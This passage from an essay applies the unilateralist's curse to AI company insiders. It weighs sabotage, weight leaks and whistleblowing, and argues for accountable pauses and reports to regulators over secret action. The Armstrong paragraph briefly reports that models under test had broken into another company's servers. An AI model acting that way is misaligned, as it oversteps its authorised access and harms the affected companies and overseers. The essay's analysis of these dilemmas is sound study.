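Sabotage fits this pattern because anyone who can break the launch system has, in effect, a secret veto over every launch. Suppose a launch would do good, with V = +1, and twenty employees could each stop it. Each has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so the chance that at least one stops it is again 96.8 per cent.

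Most engineers who dislike a launch would never consider sabotage. But even rare mistakes add up across a group. If each of the twenty engineers wrongly sabotages only one good launch in a hundred, somebody will sabotage about 18 per cent of good launches, and over ten such launches the chance that at least one is sabotaged is about 87 per cent. If the company can repair the damage, each mistake does less harm, but a frustrated saboteur may try again and aim for damage that is harder to repair.

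A defender of sabotage could argue that the company is the real unilateralist. Several companies can build similar models, and the one that most underrates the danger may launch first. If launches are already too likely for this reason, a few acts of sabotage might seem to correct the bias.

The risk that the most optimistic company will launch something dangerous is a good argument for requiring outside approval. But secret sabotage lets the most pessimistic employee decide instead, and there is no reason to expect that employee's errors to cancel out the company's. Sabotage also affects only companies where somebody is worried enough to attempt it. Companies whose staff have no such worries would go on launching, so sabotage could slow the more careful companies most.

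Companies can give employees a safer kind of veto. An engineer could have the authority to pause a launch for a day if she states her reason, after which an independent group decides whether to continue. A mistaken pause would then delay the launch by only a day, and her colleagues would know what to check. The hospital engineer who blocks a lethal prescribing system and immediately tells the regulator acts in much the same way, even without that authority, because the regulator can overrule her the next day.

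### Ellsberg and other dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle of conformity looks bad when they test it on history. Daniel Ellsberg had many peers who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, and presumably most of them thought leaking would be wrong. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the documents secret.

One of their three replies is that successful bold acts may be easier to remember than failed ones. This is plausible, but people also rarely hear about harmful secrets that nobody exposed, so the record is incomplete on both sides.

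Another reply is that the imagined vote could include the public, many of whom might have supported the leak. Including them seems fairer, since they were paying for the war and fighting in it. But a leaker can easily persuade herself that the public would agree with her, and she can't ask people without revealing the secret. Showing the documents to members of Congress first, as Ellsberg did, is at least a partial test.

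Finally, they say the curse may be real but useful, because other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act, and the curse then brings the number of bold acts closer to the right level. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, thinks this is generally true. He lists forces that already discourage people from acting alone, such as loyalty to friends, the wish to fit in, punishment, and the difficulty of finding anything better to do. A general principle of conformity would add one more. He would rather have people who favour caution point to specific harms.

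His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. These are poor tests of the model because slaveholders and Nazis did not share the rescuers' goals, so their opposition was not evidence that the rescues would do harm. A commenter on the essay similarly says that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. Likewise, the person who changed the engineer's figure shouldn't have a say in whether she reports the change.

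The case of Stanislav Petrov, another of Hornbein's examples, arguably supports having a second judge. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly decided that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. His job was to assess an alarm before others acted on it.

Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thinks the dangers there are already widely understood. That is less convincing for AI, because people inside the companies disagree a great deal about how dangerous a new model is, and its weights may work as a weapon even though the company built it for something else. His objection is strongest against people who use the curse to discourage reports, since the regulator the engineer reports to can correct her if she is wrong.

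Armstrong agrees with the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters everywhere, because societies have built institutions that limit the damage from individual mistakes. Courts, markets and universities all let people pursue ideas that most others think are wrong, and then test those ideas. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. When he wrote this in 2016, he excluded the AI of the time, but by 2026 models under test had broken into another company's servers. The legal channels for reporting have also grown since then, which makes a report safer to send but doesn't reduce the danger of leaked weights.

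### When most people stay silent

In the basic model, employees risk nothing by acting, so they act whenever they think it would help. Real insiders often have a lot to lose. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that exit agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign would essentially have barred people from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even using only public information. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce those terms. AIWI has since documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who suffered personally for raising concerns.

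The effect of fear depends heavily on how many people know about the problem. Suppose fear stops nine out of ten employees who would otherwise act. If twenty people know, somebody still takes a harmful step 27 per cent of the time and a good one 83 per cent of the time, so fear prevents many mistakes but also a moderate number of good steps. If only two people know, somebody takes the good step just 16 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without the fear.

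The principle of conformity could be bad advice for a frightened employee who is one of two people to have seen a falsified test, because her fear has probably already made her more cautious than the curse requires. Fear also doesn't select for good judgment, since it is likely to silence someone with a mortgage and a work visa, however good their evidence, before it silences someone reckless.

The pressure to stay silent varies between workplaces. Evan Hubinger kept working at Anthropic while saying publicly that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported. Transformer reported in 2025 that OpenAI had published its internal whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. Someone who can safely speak under her own name has less reason to attribute her colleagues' silence to fear, and more reason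 to ask whether they disagree with her.

Workers' fear of punishment is a reason to make reporting safer, but a much weaker reason to be less careful about posting a model's weights. Protecting people who report lets more of them come forward, and someone still checks their claims. If a company removed every penalty for leaking a model, it would encourage people who are wrong to leak as well as those who are right, and nobody could correct the mistakes in time.

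### When everyone makes the same mistake

Twenty employees who read the same faulty log will tend to make the same mistake. Their errors aren't independent, so the danger grows more slowly with numbers than it does in the model. If their errors were always identical, the chance that at least one of them would act wrongly would stay at 15.9 per cent, the same as for one person.

That weakens the curse, but also the remedy. If the assessors shared the employees' error completely, they would approve the harmful step whenever the employees wanted it, so consulting them would achieve nothing. If only half the variation in everyone's errors comes from a common source, such as a misleading report they have all read, at least one of the twenty takes the harmful step alone about 65 per cent of the time. With the panel, the harmful step happens about 11 per cent of the time, which is still more than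 three times as often as when the errors were independent.

A similar problem arises when people take their opinions from the same few sources. A commenter on Hornbein's essay imagines that 90 per cent of a population follows one guru. A majority vote would then mostly reflect the guru's opinion, so agreement among a few people who had reached their views separately could be better evidence. At an AI company, fifty colleagues who trust the same head of safety may provide little more information than the head of safety alone.

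The engineer can learn more from one person who reruns the hacking test than from ten who have read her copy of the log. If a second test with different equipment gives the same failed result, she can rule out many mistakes she and her colleagues might share. But she still wouldn't know why somebody changed the figure.
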